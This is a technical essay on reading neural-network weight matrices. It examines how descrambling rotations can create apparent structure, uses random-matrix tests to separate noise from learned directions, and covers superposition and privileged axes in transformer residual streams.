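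A readable picture can also fit more than one algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that transformers that learn modular addition arrange the numbers in circles and then use one of two methods, the "Clock" or the "Pizza". Finding the frequencies of the circles doesn't reveal which method the network uses.

Researchers have disagreed over which property to use in networks that learn to combine permutations, such as those of five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained the units by representations, a generalisation of frequencies. Stander and colleagues (2024) explained the same kind of network by cosets, equal-sized sets of permutations on which a unit's weights are constant. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. Each unit in the main circuits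 corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small set. With five vectors there are 25 kinds of unit, which fit into a 5 × 5 grid. A heat map arranges them in a single line, so some neighbours in the grid end up apart.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. If an explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee is weak. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five objects, and the calculation ran three times faster than checking every input. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee, although it describes a real regularity in the weights.

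## Does rotating a hidden layer reveal structure or create it?

Rotating a hidden layer can both reveal structure and create it. Rotating the hidden axis of a weight matrix never changes how strongly the layer responds to a given input, so a layer that blocks certain input frequencies blocks them in every rotation. But the pattern along the hidden axis depends mostly on the rule for choosing the rotation. The right rule can turn a matrix of random numbers into smooth waves or give it a bright diagonal.

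### How the descrambler method works

A search over the n! orders of a hidden layer has to jump from one order to another, so it has no gradient to follow. Amey and colleagues therefore widened the search from reorderings to rotations, which form a continuous family. (A reordering that swaps just two units has determinant −1, so it counts as a rotation only after one sign flip.) They call the set of permitted transformations a descrambler group. Their procedure for a layer k has four steps:

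1. Run the training data X through the network and record the weighted sums in layer k, with one row per hidden unit and one column per example. Call this table S. For the first layer, S = W₁X.
2. Insert the identity matrix into the network in the form P⁻¹P, just after the weight matrix W_k. The network's output stays the same.
3. Choose the rotation P that makes the columns of PS as smooth as possible, by minimising ‖DPS‖². The matrix D computes the second derivative along the hidden axis, which is large where the values bend sharply from one position to the next.
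4. Plot PW_k in place of W_k.

Without a restriction on P, the best choice would be P = 0, which makes every signal perfectly flat. Amey and colleagues keep P a rotation by writing it as

P = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q),

where Q is antisymmetric, meaning Qᵀ = −Q. This is the Cayley transform. For two hidden units, Q contains one free number q, and P turns the plane by an angle of 2 arctan q, so q = 0.27 gives about 30 degrees and q = 1 gives 90. For 80 units, Q contains 3,160 free numbers. An ordinary optimiser can adjust them, starting from Q = 0, which means no rotation.

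A rotation can flatten any single signal. For example, (2, −2, 2, −2) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, so some rotation turns the first into the second. The search is informative only because the same P has to work for all the training signals.

The method gives a new way to read the layer's signals, but it isn't a symmetry of the network. A general rotation P, unlike a reordering, doesn't commute with the activation function F_k, so the rotated matrix PW_k isn't the weight matrix of an equivalent network. The network computes F_k(P⁻¹(PW_k x)), and dropping P⁻¹ would change the outputs. Inserting P⁻¹P after the activation doesn't fix this, because P⁻¹ merges with the next matrix but P remains.

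### What the method found in DEERNet

DEERNet turns magnetic-resonance traces into distributions of the distance between two tags. Each distance contributes an oscillation to the trace, with a frequency proportional to one over the distance cubed. The trace is the sum of these oscillations, plus noise and a slowly changing baseline. Recovering the distance distribution from the trace is ill-posed, meaning a little noise in the trace can greatly change the answer.

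Amey and colleagues trained their networks on 100,000 artificial traces. The two-layer version, with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, has an S-shaped activation after W₁ and a final function that keeps the outputs positive. The researchers shortened its hidden axis to 80 positions by removing directions with insignificant singular values.

The raw W₁ looked like noise. After the search it showed a pattern of interlocking waves. A Fourier transform along both axes turned this into a table of how strongly each input frequency feeds each frequency along the hidden axis, from which Amey and colleagues read off three operations:

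- A low-pass filter removes high-frequency noise.
- A notch filter at frequency zero removes the baseline, which doesn't oscillate.
- The remaining frequencies move to new positions, roughly as if the layer took the cube root of the frequency axis. This would suit a signal whose frequencies depend on the cube of the distance.

Amey and colleagues ran a separate search for W₂ that rewarded smoothness in the activated hidden signals and in W₂ itself along the hidden axis. The resulting W₂ maps fast oscillations to short distances and slow oscillations to long ones. In its singular value decomposition, the patterns on the hidden side were slightly distorted sine waves. Those on the distance side resembled Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves that swing between −1 and 1 more often as their degree rises. Only fairly low degrees appeared, so the network can't produce very jagged distributions.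 They think this is how the network keeps noise from overwhelming the answer.

They supported this account in two ways. First, they descrambled 100 networks trained from different starting weights and arrived at the same interpretation each time, apart from circular shifts along the hidden axis, overall signs and the phases of the waves. Second, they built a replica without a neural network, using a standard notch filter, a standard low-pass filter and one matrix that turns clean traces into distance distributions. The replica performed about as well as the networks, although some inputs required adjusting the filter bands.

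The replica is good evidence that this sequence of operations solves the problem, but weaker evidence that DEERNet solves it the same way. Amey and colleagues calculated the replica's final matrix from the physics of the experiment, not from the network's weights, and an engineer who had never seen DEERNet might well remove the noise and the baseline first.

In a version with three weight matrices, Amey and colleagues found after descrambling that the middle matrix reversed the phases of only some frequencies. Orthogonal matrices fall into two separate families, one with determinant 1 and one with determinant −1, and gradient descent can't cross from one to the other in small steps. The researchers suggest that if the starting weights put the network in the wrong family, the middle layer could supply the missing reflection. As they predicted, the middle matrix's determinant was negative.

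This test can't support the claim. Swapping two hidden units exchanges two rows or two columns of the middle matrix, which flips the sign of its determinant but leaves the network's function unchanged. Since training is equally likely to produce either order, the determinant is negative half the time, whatever the layer does.

### The smoothest rotation has a formula

Sule and colleagues showed that one can write down the smoothest rotation directly, without the search. Their solution combines two lists of directions along the hidden axis.

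The first list comes from the signals. It contains the principal components u₁, u₂, … of S, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much of the signals' total energy they carry. The second list comes from D. It contains waves t₁, t₂, … sorted from the smoothest to the roughest. The first wave is constant, the next two complete one cycle along the hidden axis, the next two complete two cycles, and so on. The best P turns u₁ into t₁, u₂ into t₂ and so on down the lists:

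P = TUᵀ,

where T and U have these directions as their columns.

The total roughness of the rotated signals is then the sum of each component's energy times the roughness of its wave. Giving stronger components smoother waves keeps this sum small. With four hidden units and simple second differences, the waves have roughness 0, 4, 4 and 16. If the components have energies 100, 25, 4 and 1, pairing them with the waves in that order gives 0 + 100 + 16 + 16 = 132, while the reverse order gives 1,716.

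The waves depend only on D and the number of hidden units. The network has no influence on them. Theorem 2 in the paper works out what this means for the weights when the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. If the layer has no more outputs than inputs and its singular values are all different, then with enough data the descrambled matrix turns an input x into

t₁σ₁⟨v₁, x⟩ + t₂σ₂⟨v₂, x⟩ + …,

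where ⟨v, x⟩ is the dot product. The singular values σ and the input patterns v come from the weights. The shapes along the hidden axis are the waves t, which come from the smoothness rule. A matrix of random numbers meets the conditions too, so descrambling would also give it smooth waves along the hidden axis.

So would a layer that merely copies its inputs. The 4 × 4 permuted identity from earlier copied inputs 1 to 4 with gains of 1, 1, 2 and 0.5. With uncorrelated inputs of equal strength, one of the smoothest rotations produces this:

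```
copying layer             after smoothing
0   0   2   0              0.71   0     1   0.25
1   0   0   0              0      0.71  1  -0.25
0   0   0   0.5           -0.71   0     1   0.25
0   1   0   0              0     -0.71  1  -0.25
```

Each column on the right is a wave whose strength equals the gain of that input. The original matrix had one non-zero entry per row, a pattern visible in any order, and smoothing has hidden it. If all the gains had been equal, every rotation would have been equally smooth, so the search could not have ranked them. Smoothness is therefore the wrong criterion for finding a hidden identity.

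Theorem 2 makes the strong assumption that the inputs are uncorrelated, but Sule and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately for smooth signals with enough added noise. This case is closer to DEERNet's situation.

They also consider convolutional layers, whose outputs already have a readable order, and conclude that descrambling such a layer only reorders its units. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because it ends with P = TΠᵀTᵀ, where Π is a permutation, and this matrix reorders the waves rather than the units.

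An edge detector that computes 2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁ at each position of a circle responds most strongly to alternating inputs, turning (1, −1, 1, −1) into (4, −4, 4, −4). The smoothest rotation flips the sign of every second row, so the output becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). The edge detector now looks like a layer that produces flat signals, a change that reordering its rows could not make.

### Which features of DEERNet come from its weights?

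A rotation preserves lengths, so ‖PWx‖ = ‖Wx‖ for every input x. More generally,

(PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW.

The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products between the columns of W. Rotating the hidden axis leaves them unchanged, and two matrices of the same size with the same WᵀW are always rotations or reflections of each other. So WᵀW holds everything about W that stays the same when the hidden axis is rotated or reflected. For a first layer, the rows and columns of WᵀW are both in the order of the inputs.

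On the input side, DEERNet's notch and low-pass filters pass this test. A notch at frequency zero means that W₁ maps a constant trace to almost zero, which can be checked by summing each row of the raw matrix. The low-pass filter means that W₁ responds weakly to fast oscillations, and this remains true under any rotation of the hidden layer.

In the closed-form solution, a pattern's position on the hidden frequency axis is its rank by strength. The cube-root curve that Amey and colleagues saw therefore relates each pattern's input frequency to its rank. This may be an interesting fact about the weights, but it doesn't mean that the layer converts one frequency into another, because its hidden units have no frequency axis of their own.

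Sule and colleagues checked whether the patterns were a by-product of D or of the training data. They scaled the right singular vectors of W₁, which lie along the time axis and involve no rotation of the hidden units, by their singular values. The Fourier transform of the result showed cubic streaks like those of the physical equation that links distances to traces, but noisier. They conclude that the filter interpretation is at least partly correct and that the first layer approximately inverts the equation.

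They also compared several ways of finding P. The rotations looked quite different, but the descrambled weights were nearly the same. For each version, they measured how much of the norm of PW₁ lay outside the low-frequency band from −10 to 10 along the hidden axis.

| How they found P | Share of norm outside the band |
|---|---|
| No descrambling | 0.786 |
| Search starting from no rotation | 0.059 |
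| Search starting from the waves T | 0.054 |
| Search with rescaled coordinates | 0.076 |
| Eigendecomposition (closed form) | 0.0097 |

Sule and colleagues prefer the eigendecomposition because it gives the sharpest cut-off. But the band lies along the hidden axis, where the smoothness rule favors low frequencies. A sharper cut-off therefore shows that the calculation came closer to the smoothest solution, and isn't additional evidence that the network contains a band-pass filter.

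The size of the drop does contain some information. The band has room for 21 waves, which the closed form assigns to the 21 strongest components of the signals. For an 80 × 256 matrix of pure Gaussian noise with uncorrelated inputs, the same procedure would still leave about 0.73 of the norm outside the band. In DEERNet it left less than 0.01, or about 0.01% of the squared norm. Nearly all of the layer's weight must therefore lie in a few directions, which is a real property of the trained matrix. (The comparison is approximate, because real traces are correlated.)

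The agreement among the 100 networks is also partly guaranteed by the smoothness rule, which gives every network the same waves along the hidden axis. The rule also explains the remaining differences. D treats the last hidden position as a neighbour of the first, so the signals stay equally smooth if they are all shifted around the circle, if their signs are flipped, or if the phase of a wave changes. The agreement along the time axis is more informative, because the rule doesn't determine which input patterns each network learned.

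In the second layer, the search was bound to produce sine waves on the hidden side. One of its two objectives was to make W₂ smooth along the hidden axis, and the best solution to that objective alone turns the singular vectors on that side into the waves t₁, t₂, …. Amey and colleagues attribute the distortions in the sine waves to imperfect training, but a compromise between the two objectives could also cause them.

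The Chebyshev-like curves are stronger evidence of structure. They run along the distance axis, which has labels, so rotating the hidden axis can't change them. The input patterns of W₁ and the output patterns of W₂ are readable without descrambling. Amey and colleagues write that singular vectors are informative only after descrambling, but for DEERNet's two matrices this applies only to the vectors on the hidden side.

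Sule and colleagues confirmed this for the outputs. They computed the principal components of the second layer's signals directly and again found curves that resembled a family of orthogonal polynomials. Each curve overlapped mainly with a few neighbouring degrees among the first 20 Chebyshev polynomials, so the match is real but only approximate.

### A speech filter with half its norm on the diagonal

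Amey and colleagues' other example involves a diagonal instead of waves. They trained a network to remove noise from speech recordings, following MathWorks' *Denoise Speech Using Deep Learning Networks* but leaving out the biases. The recipe splits a recording into short overlapping frames and measures the strength of 129 frequencies in each. The network receives 1,032 numbers, from the current frame and the seven before it, and estimates the 129 strengths in the clean speech. In the current edition of the recipe, each of the two hidden layers has 1,024 ReLU units, so the first weight matrix is almost square.

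A plot of that matrix looked like noise. But its input axis consists of eight blocks of 129 frequencies, and averaging over the blocks revealed a filter that mostly rejected some frequencies and passed combinations of others. This suggested that the layer mainly weakened unwanted frequencies. If so, the matrix should be nearly diagonal once the hidden axis follows the order of the input frequencies.

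Smoothness was unsuitable here because neighbouring frequencies in speech can have very different strengths. Amey and colleagues offer two criteria that favour a diagonal structure: maximising the trace of PW or maximising the sum of its squared diagonal entries. They used the second.

The best rotation they found put about 50% of the matrix's Frobenius norm on the main diagonal. Much of the rest was on other diagonals, which connect the same frequencies across different time blocks. They interpreted the main diagonal as a soft low-pass filter and the others as averaging or cancellation between frames.

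Amey and colleagues call the diagonal's share of the norm "only" about half, and they don't claim it means that the layer contained a hidden, weighted identity. But a reader who saw the raw matrix next to the descrambled one could easily draw that conclusion.

### How much of a diagonal can a rotation make from noise?

A suitable rotation or reflection gives any square matrix a strong diagonal. Take the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and choose P = VUᵀ. Then

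PW = VUᵀUΣVᵀ = VΣVᵀ.

The result is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are the singular values of W, none of which is negative. This is the polar decomposition. For example:

```
    W             P              PW
1   -1        0.6   0.8        3   1
3    2       -0.8   0.6        1   2
```

The squared norm is 15 before and after. The diagonal's share of it rises from 5/15, or 33%, to 13/15, or 87%.

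This choice of P also gives the largest possible trace. For any orthogonal P, the trace of PW equals

z₁σ₁ + z₂σ₂ + … + zₙσₙ,

where the z's are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀPU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, so the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values. The choice P = VUᵀ makes every z equal to 1 and reaches that maximum, whatever the matrix has learned. (If W has a negative determinant, the best P is a reflection. The Cayley transform allows only rotations, which lose twice the smallest singular value, a negligible amount in a large matrix.)

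The trace in turn sets a minimum for the diagonal's share of the squared norm. For a given sum, n numbers have the smallest squares when they are all equal. The diagonal's squared entries therefore add up to at least (σ₁ + … + σₙ)²/n, and its share is at least

(σ₁ + … + σₙ)² / (n(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)).

After the best rotation, the diagonal's share of the squared norm is at least the squared mean of the singular values divided by the mean of their squares. For large n × n matrices of independent noise, the singular values follow the quarter-circle law. *Around the circular law* (2011) gives its density as √(4 − s²)/π for s between 0 and 2, when each entry has variance 1/n. The mean singular value is then 8/(3π), or about 0.849, and the mean square is 1. The best rotation therefore puts at least 0.849², or about 72%, of the squared norm of pure noise on the diagonal.

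Reordering alone could put at most about 1.4% there for 1,000 units. A rotation of 1,024 hidden units has far more freedom, with 523,776 adjustable numbers, about half as many as the matrix has entries. The speech matrix has eight more columns than rows, which lowers the noise figure only from 72.0% to 71.5%.

The comparison with the speech network depends on whether "50% of the Frobenius norm" refers to the norm itself or to its square, because half of the norm is only a quarter of the squared norm.

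| Matrix after rotation | Diagonal's share of norm | Diagonal's share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Square Gaussian noise | At least 85% | At least 72% |
| Speech network, if the 50% refers to the norm | 50% | 25% |
| Speech network, if the 50% refers to the squared norm | 71% | 50% |

On either reading, the trained matrix has a weaker diagonal than noise would have, so the 50% alone is not evidence of a hidden identity. If the search came close to the best rotation, the 50% is evidence against a full identity, because a rotation or reflection that turned W into a multiple of the identity would put 100% of the norm on the diagonal. Such a rotation or reflection exists exactly when all the singular values of W are equal, and one can check that without searching for a rotation.

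A partial identity is harder to rule out. The share that a rotation can guarantee depends on how evenly the singular values are spread:

| Singular values of a square matrix | Guaranteed share of squared norm |
|---|---|
| All equal | 100% |
| Falling in a straight line to zero | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 72% |
| Half equal, half zero | 50% |
| One eighth equal, the rest zero | 12.5% |

These are minimum values, and a matrix with real structure can exceed them. A layer that copied one of the eight time blocks and ignored the other seven would have the spectrum in the last row, but the right rotation would put all of its norm on the diagonal. If the speech matrix had a similar spectrum, 50% would be far more than chance could explain, but it would be unremarkable if half the matrix's singular values were equal and the rest were zero. Amey and colleagues don't report the layer's singular values,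 so the correct baseline is unknown.

A control experiment could test whether the layer treats the inputs separately. It would multiply W on the right by random rotations, which keep the singular values but destroy any relation to particular input frequencies, and then run the same search on each rotated matrix. Only the amount by which W does better than these controls would count as evidence of separate treatment.

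### The repetition that was visible before the search

The speech matrix has structure that the rotation can't have created. Before searching for a rotation, Amey and colleagues computed the autocorrelation of the matrix's rows, which measures how closely a row resembles a shifted copy of itself. The average over all rows showed a faint repetition every 129 entries. Each frame has 129 frequencies, so the weights for a given frequency tend to be similar in different frames.

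Apart from normalisation, this average is the sum of the dot products between columns 129 places apart. Those dot products are entries of WᵀW, so rotating the hidden units does not change them. Even a weak repetition is unlikely to be due to chance. In a noise matrix of this size, the correlation between two columns typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, and averaging over the 903 pairs at that distance reduces it to about 0.001.

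The repetition also explains the additional diagonals. With the trace criterion, the descrambled matrix H = VΣVᵀ is the square root of WᵀW. If columns 129 places apart are correlated, H tends to have larger entries 129 places from its main diagonal. Amey and colleagues' criterion differs slightly, but it also rewards only the main diagonal. Rotated noise would have a bright main diagonal and no others.

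Even the main diagonal contains some information about the weights. The search guarantees that the diagonal is bright overall but doesn't determine which parts are brighter. A frequency with small weights has a short column in W, and rotating the hidden layer doesn't change that length. The soft low-pass filter could therefore be genuine, and plotting the column lengths of the raw matrix would be a way to check.

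Whether the network uses this repetition is less certain. In the MathWorks recipe, neighbouring frames share 75% of their samples, so a frequency that is strong in one frame is usually strong in the next. Each gradient for a row of W₁ is a weighted sum of input vectors, so training on such data tends to make the weights repeat every 129 entries, even if the repetition doesn't improve the output. Testing whether the layer averages or cancels frequencies between frames would require changing the weights for the earlier frames and measuring how the cleaned-up speech changes.

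## How much of the disorder would remain after perfect reordering?

Even in the best order, many trained weight matrices would still look mostly like noise. Random starting values can survive training, one feature can be spread over many units, and where no nonlinearity fixes the axes, each coordinate can be an arbitrary mixture of features. Reordering rows and columns removes none of this. It doesn't change the singular values either, so one can use them to test how closely a matrix resembles noise without first finding the best order.

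### The singular values of pure noise

Take a large m × n matrix, with m no larger than n, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Almost all its singular values lie between

σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m),

and their histogram follows a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. (The quarter-circle law is the square case.) For a 512 × 512 matrix with the common starting value σ = 1/√512, the range is 0 to 2. A learned direction with a singular value of 5 would lie far outside it.

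The gaps between neighbouring singular values provide a second test. In a noise matrix the values repel each other, so tiny gaps are rare. If the average gap is 1, a gap of size s has a probability density of about (πs/2)e^(−πs²/4), which is zero at s = 0. In a permuted identity with independent random gains, the singular values are the sizes of the gains, which don't repel each other, so tiny gaps are common. But a little added noise would restore the repulsion, so this test detects only a permuted identity with almost no noise.

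### Image classifiers keep much of their starting noise

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow applied both tests to image classifiers. Their main example was a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units each, and 10 outputs. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without weight decay until it classified every training image correctly. They also tested a wider fully connected network, a small convolutional network, and the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19.

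In the main example's second weight matrix, most singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, with parameters close to those at the start, though the fit after training had one extra adjustable parameter. A few singular values were larger than any in the starting matrix. The gaps between singular values did not depart significantly from the noise formula in any layer tested, including those of the ImageNet classifiers. Most singular vectors had entries that looked like Gaussian noise, and the clear exceptions belonged mainly to the largest singular values.

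The network was trained without weight decay, which would have shrunk the starting weights, so leftover starting noise is the natural explanation for the bulk of this spectrum. The gap test alone is weaker evidence, because many matrices that aren't noise also pass it. Thamm and colleagues give an example in which all these tests would fail. If a network learns to perfectly imitate a second network whose weights are random, it has learned everything there is to learn, but its matrices look random.

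Researchers disagree about the shape of the spectrum's upper end. *SETOL* (2025) treats noise plus a few large values as one case in a broader theory of heavy-tailed spectra. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the large values follow a power law, as that theory suggests for well-trained networks, and rejected the power law in six of eight layers.

### How a wide network can learn while its weights barely move

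If a unit has n inputs of size 1 and random starting weights of ±1/√n, its weighted sum is typically about 1 in size, because most of the terms cancel. If training then moves every weight by 1/n in the direction that raises the sum, the changes add up, and the sum rises by n × 1/n = 1. With 10,000 inputs, each weight of size 0.01 moves by only 0.0001, or 1%, but the sum changes by about its original size.

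A learned change can be the strongest part of a weight matrix and still be hard to see in a heat map, whatever the order of the units. Suppose the change to an n × n matrix is s·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors spread evenly over all the units. It has one nonzero singular value, s, and entries of size s/n. For n = 10,000 and s = 3, it shifts each cell of the heat map by 0.0003 in any order, which is 3% of the typical noise of 0.01. But it stretches v by a factor of 3, while the noise can't stretch any vector by more than a factor of about 2.

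When the weights stay this close to their starting values W₀, the network's output f is almost a linear function of the weight changes:

f(W) ≈ f(W₀) + (W − W₀)·∇f(W₀).

Researchers call this lazy learning, and the opposite rich learning. Width makes lazy learning possible but doesn't guarantee it. Thamm and colleagues controlled laziness in their 512-unit networks by multiplying the final scores by a factor α and dividing the loss by α².

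| Regime | α | Test accuracy | Spectrum of the second matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | More large values |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | A few large values |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | Almost unchanged from the start |

In the lazy network, resetting the second matrix to its starting values lowered accuracy only from 50.4% to 42.3%, so that layer contributed little of what the network had learned. Thamm and colleagues then analysed W − W₀, the difference between the trained and starting weights. The singular vectors for its largest singular values were no longer random, so the noise had hidden the learned part. Someone who has only the finished weights can't do this subtraction.

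### Noise and structure in language models

In large language models, a noise-like spectrum is less likely to come from the starting weights, because training usually includes weight decay. With an average learning rate of 0.00015, a decay strength of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, all plausible values for a large model, decay would shrink each starting weight by a factor of about 1,800 (e^7.5). Anything noise-like that remains must then come from training, either as the accumulated effect of random batches or as learned structure too spread out for the test to detect.

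*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Query matrices departed strongly from the law in all three models, while attention-output matrices stayed close to it. To check that the departures were learned, the paper also compared the singular vectors with the main directions of the signals entering each layer. The overlap was greatest for vectors whose singular values fell outside the noise range.

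Some of those values were below the range expected from noise. A rectangular noise matrix has no singular values near zero, so a value below that range means that training has suppressed a direction. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest values before fine-tuning on a question-answering task made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply.

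*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger count of learned directions. The paper analyses 11 models and reports that about 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in an average query matrix of LLaMA-2-7B lie above the noise range. This count depends on the noise estimate, which is the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix, the standard formula then puts the upper edge of the noise range at twice the median. But in a square matrix of pure noise, 31% of the squared singular values exceed twice the median.

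| Matrix | Average number above the edge | Number expected from pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 1,519 of 4,096 | 1,288 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 1,392 of 4,096 | 1,288 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, attention output | 1,393 of 4,096 | 1,288 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 341 of 1,024 | 138 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 219 of 1,024 | 138 |

The last column is calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law and assumes that Dewage and colleagues used the standard formula for the edge. If so, most of the values they count as signal in LLaMA-2 would also appear in noise. The calculation also accounts for much of the drop in the count for value matrices from LLaMA-2 to LLaMA-3, which they attribute to LLaMA-3's sharing of value heads. Sharing makes the matrix narrower, which alone lowers the count expected from noise from 1,288 to 138. In LLaMA-2, query matrices still have more values above the edge than attention-output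 matrices, consistent with the findings of Staats and colleagues. Key matrices average 1,517, almost as many as query matrices.

Dewage and colleagues also removed singular values and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 25%. Removing all the values above the edge in Mistral-7B's attention matrices reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 81% to 26%. This drop is unsurprising if the removed values account for most of the squared norm. In a more informative test, they removed 7,013 values below the edge, about a fifth of all the singular values in LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 66% to 25%. So singular values that such a threshold classifies as noise can be essential to the model.

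Singular values also describe only how strongly a matrix acts, not what it acts on. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked GPT-2 and LLaMA models during pretraining and found that the relative sizes of the singular values settled early, while the weights were still far from their final values. It compared the current and final lists of singular values by their cosine, but such lists easily reach high cosines. Even the singular values of a square random matrix have a cosine of 0.85 with a list of equal values. Still, the finding fits with *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, which found that starting a new model with the spectral shape or scale of a trained one doesn't reliably help it train. What the model has learned must therefore lie largely in the singular vectors.

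### Training by moving weights around

A network can also learn without changing the values of its weights. Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, noticed that when they sorted the incoming weights of each unit in a trained image classifier, the sorted lists were almost identical. In one layer of VGG16, all 4,096 lists nearly coincided. The units differed mostly in where their large and small weights were.

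They built a training method on this, called LaPerm:

1. Draw random starting weights and keep a sorted copy of each unit's incoming weights.
2. Train normally with Adam for a fixed number of batches.
3. For each unit, note the ranking of its current weights, then replace them with its starting values arranged in that ranking.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a unit starts with weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and Adam changes them to (0.05, 0.4, −0.2). The second weight is now the largest and the third the smallest, so LaPerm sets the weights to (0.2, 0.3, −0.1). At the end of training, every unit has its starting values in a new order.

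On handwritten digits, LaPerm reached a test error of about 0.24%, slightly better than Adam. On CIFAR-10 it was usually slightly behind Adam. It also worked when Qiu and Suda set many of the starting weights to zero. A ResNet50 with 70% zeros did about as well as a full network trained with Adam. In an extreme test, a linear classifier trained with weights that were all either 0 or 0.08 recognised about 85.5% of handwritten digits. Rearranging the weights after every batch worked badly, and longer intervals gave better final accuracy. All these experiments used small image collections.

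Permutation symmetry means that reordering the hidden units, which moves whole rows of W₁ together with the matching columns of W₂, leaves the output unchanged. LaPerm instead moves single weights within a row, which connects the unit differently to its inputs and changes the output. A unit with 784 inputs has 784! such arrangements, and nearly all of them compute something different. LaPerm therefore shows that a weight's position carries information, but it doesn't show whether the order of the units does.

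LaPerm also shows why the histogram of a matrix's entries is a poor test for leftover noise. It leaves the histogram the same as before training but can completely change the singular values. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses the reverse operation as a control, shuffling all the entries of a trained matrix. If a large singular value survives the shuffle, it must come from a few unusually large entries, not from how the entries were arranged.

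### More features than units

A trained matrix can also look irregular because the network stores more features than it has hidden units, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with small networks that compress a list of features and then try to restore it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

With five features and two hidden units, W has two rows and five columns. If the features are often active together, the network keeps the two most important ones and drops the rest. If each feature is rarely active, it can keep all five by pointing their columns towards the corners of a regular pentagon. One such pentagon, with columns of length 1, gives:

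```
W   =   0.94  -0.03  -0.96  -0.56   0.62
        0.34   1.00   0.28  -0.83  -0.79

WᵀW =   1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31
        0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81
       -0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81
       -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31
        0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00
```

W looks irregular in both of its possible row orders, but WᵀW shows exactly how the features interfere. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is how strongly a feature contributes to its own output, and each off-diagonal entry is how strongly it contributes to another feature's output.

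If only feature 1 is active, the outputs before the bias are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU turns these into (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), which correctly identifies feature 1 but is too weak. Longer columns would correct this. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the result is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which wrongly indicates feature 2. Superposition therefore helps only if features are rarely active together.

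No nonlinearity acts on the two hidden units, so the pentagon can also be rotated to any angle. This changes every number in W but leaves WᵀW the same, as with the dense rotations in linear copying networks. A nonlinearity on the hidden units would rule out arbitrary rotation, but the superposition would remain because two units would still have to represent five features.

Singular values can't detect superposition. Both singular values of the pentagon matrix are 1.58, and so are those of a matrix that stores only two features, each in its own unit with a weight of 1.58. WᵀW does distinguish the two matrices, but interpreting it requires one column per feature. In a language model, neither the rows nor the columns of the weight matrix correspond one-to-one to features, so one first has to find the features' directions by other means.

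### Are the axes of the residual stream special?

No nonlinearity fixes the axes of a transformer's residual stream, so symmetry alone suggests that each coordinate is an arbitrary mixture. Measurements on trained models point to some exceptions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites Elhage and colleagues (2023) and van Nierop (2024) for the finding that training creates a privileged basis, in which some coordinate axes have systematically different statistics from the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that researchers attribute this to Adam, whose updates depend on the axes. It also mentions that the normalisation step can distinguish axes through the gain it learns for each coordinate.

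Experiments on attention heads support the claim that Adam responds to the choice of axes. When Singh trained two equivalent transformers with Adam, one of them with rotated query-key coordinates, their query-key products ended up differing by 56% in relative Frobenius norm. However, this rotation changed the axes inside a head rather than those of the residual stream.

Dewage and colleagues looked for special axes in the weights by measuring, for each stream coordinate, the length of its column in the query, key and value matrices and of its row in the output matrix. They flagged lengths more than four standard deviations above the average. If the lengths varied like Gaussian noise, a matrix with 4,096 coordinates would produce about 0.13 flags. In LLaMA-2-7B, they flagged coordinate 2533 in the query matrices of all 32 layers and coordinate 1512 in the output matrices of all 32. Chance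 can't explain this, and a randomly rotated stream wouldn't show it, because the rotation would spread such a large column over thousands of coordinates. Learned gains may account for some of the query flags, since a large column can make up for a small gain.

An engineering result suggests that the model doesn't need these axes. In a translation model converted to 8-bit arithmetic, a few stream coordinates were so large that they left too little precision for the others. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) rotated the stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, which doesn't change the output in exact arithmetic. The rotation spread the large values over all coordinates and gained about two bits of precision, enough to turn garbled output into the correct translation. This also implies that the trained axes were not already random mixtures, because another rotation would then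 have made no difference.

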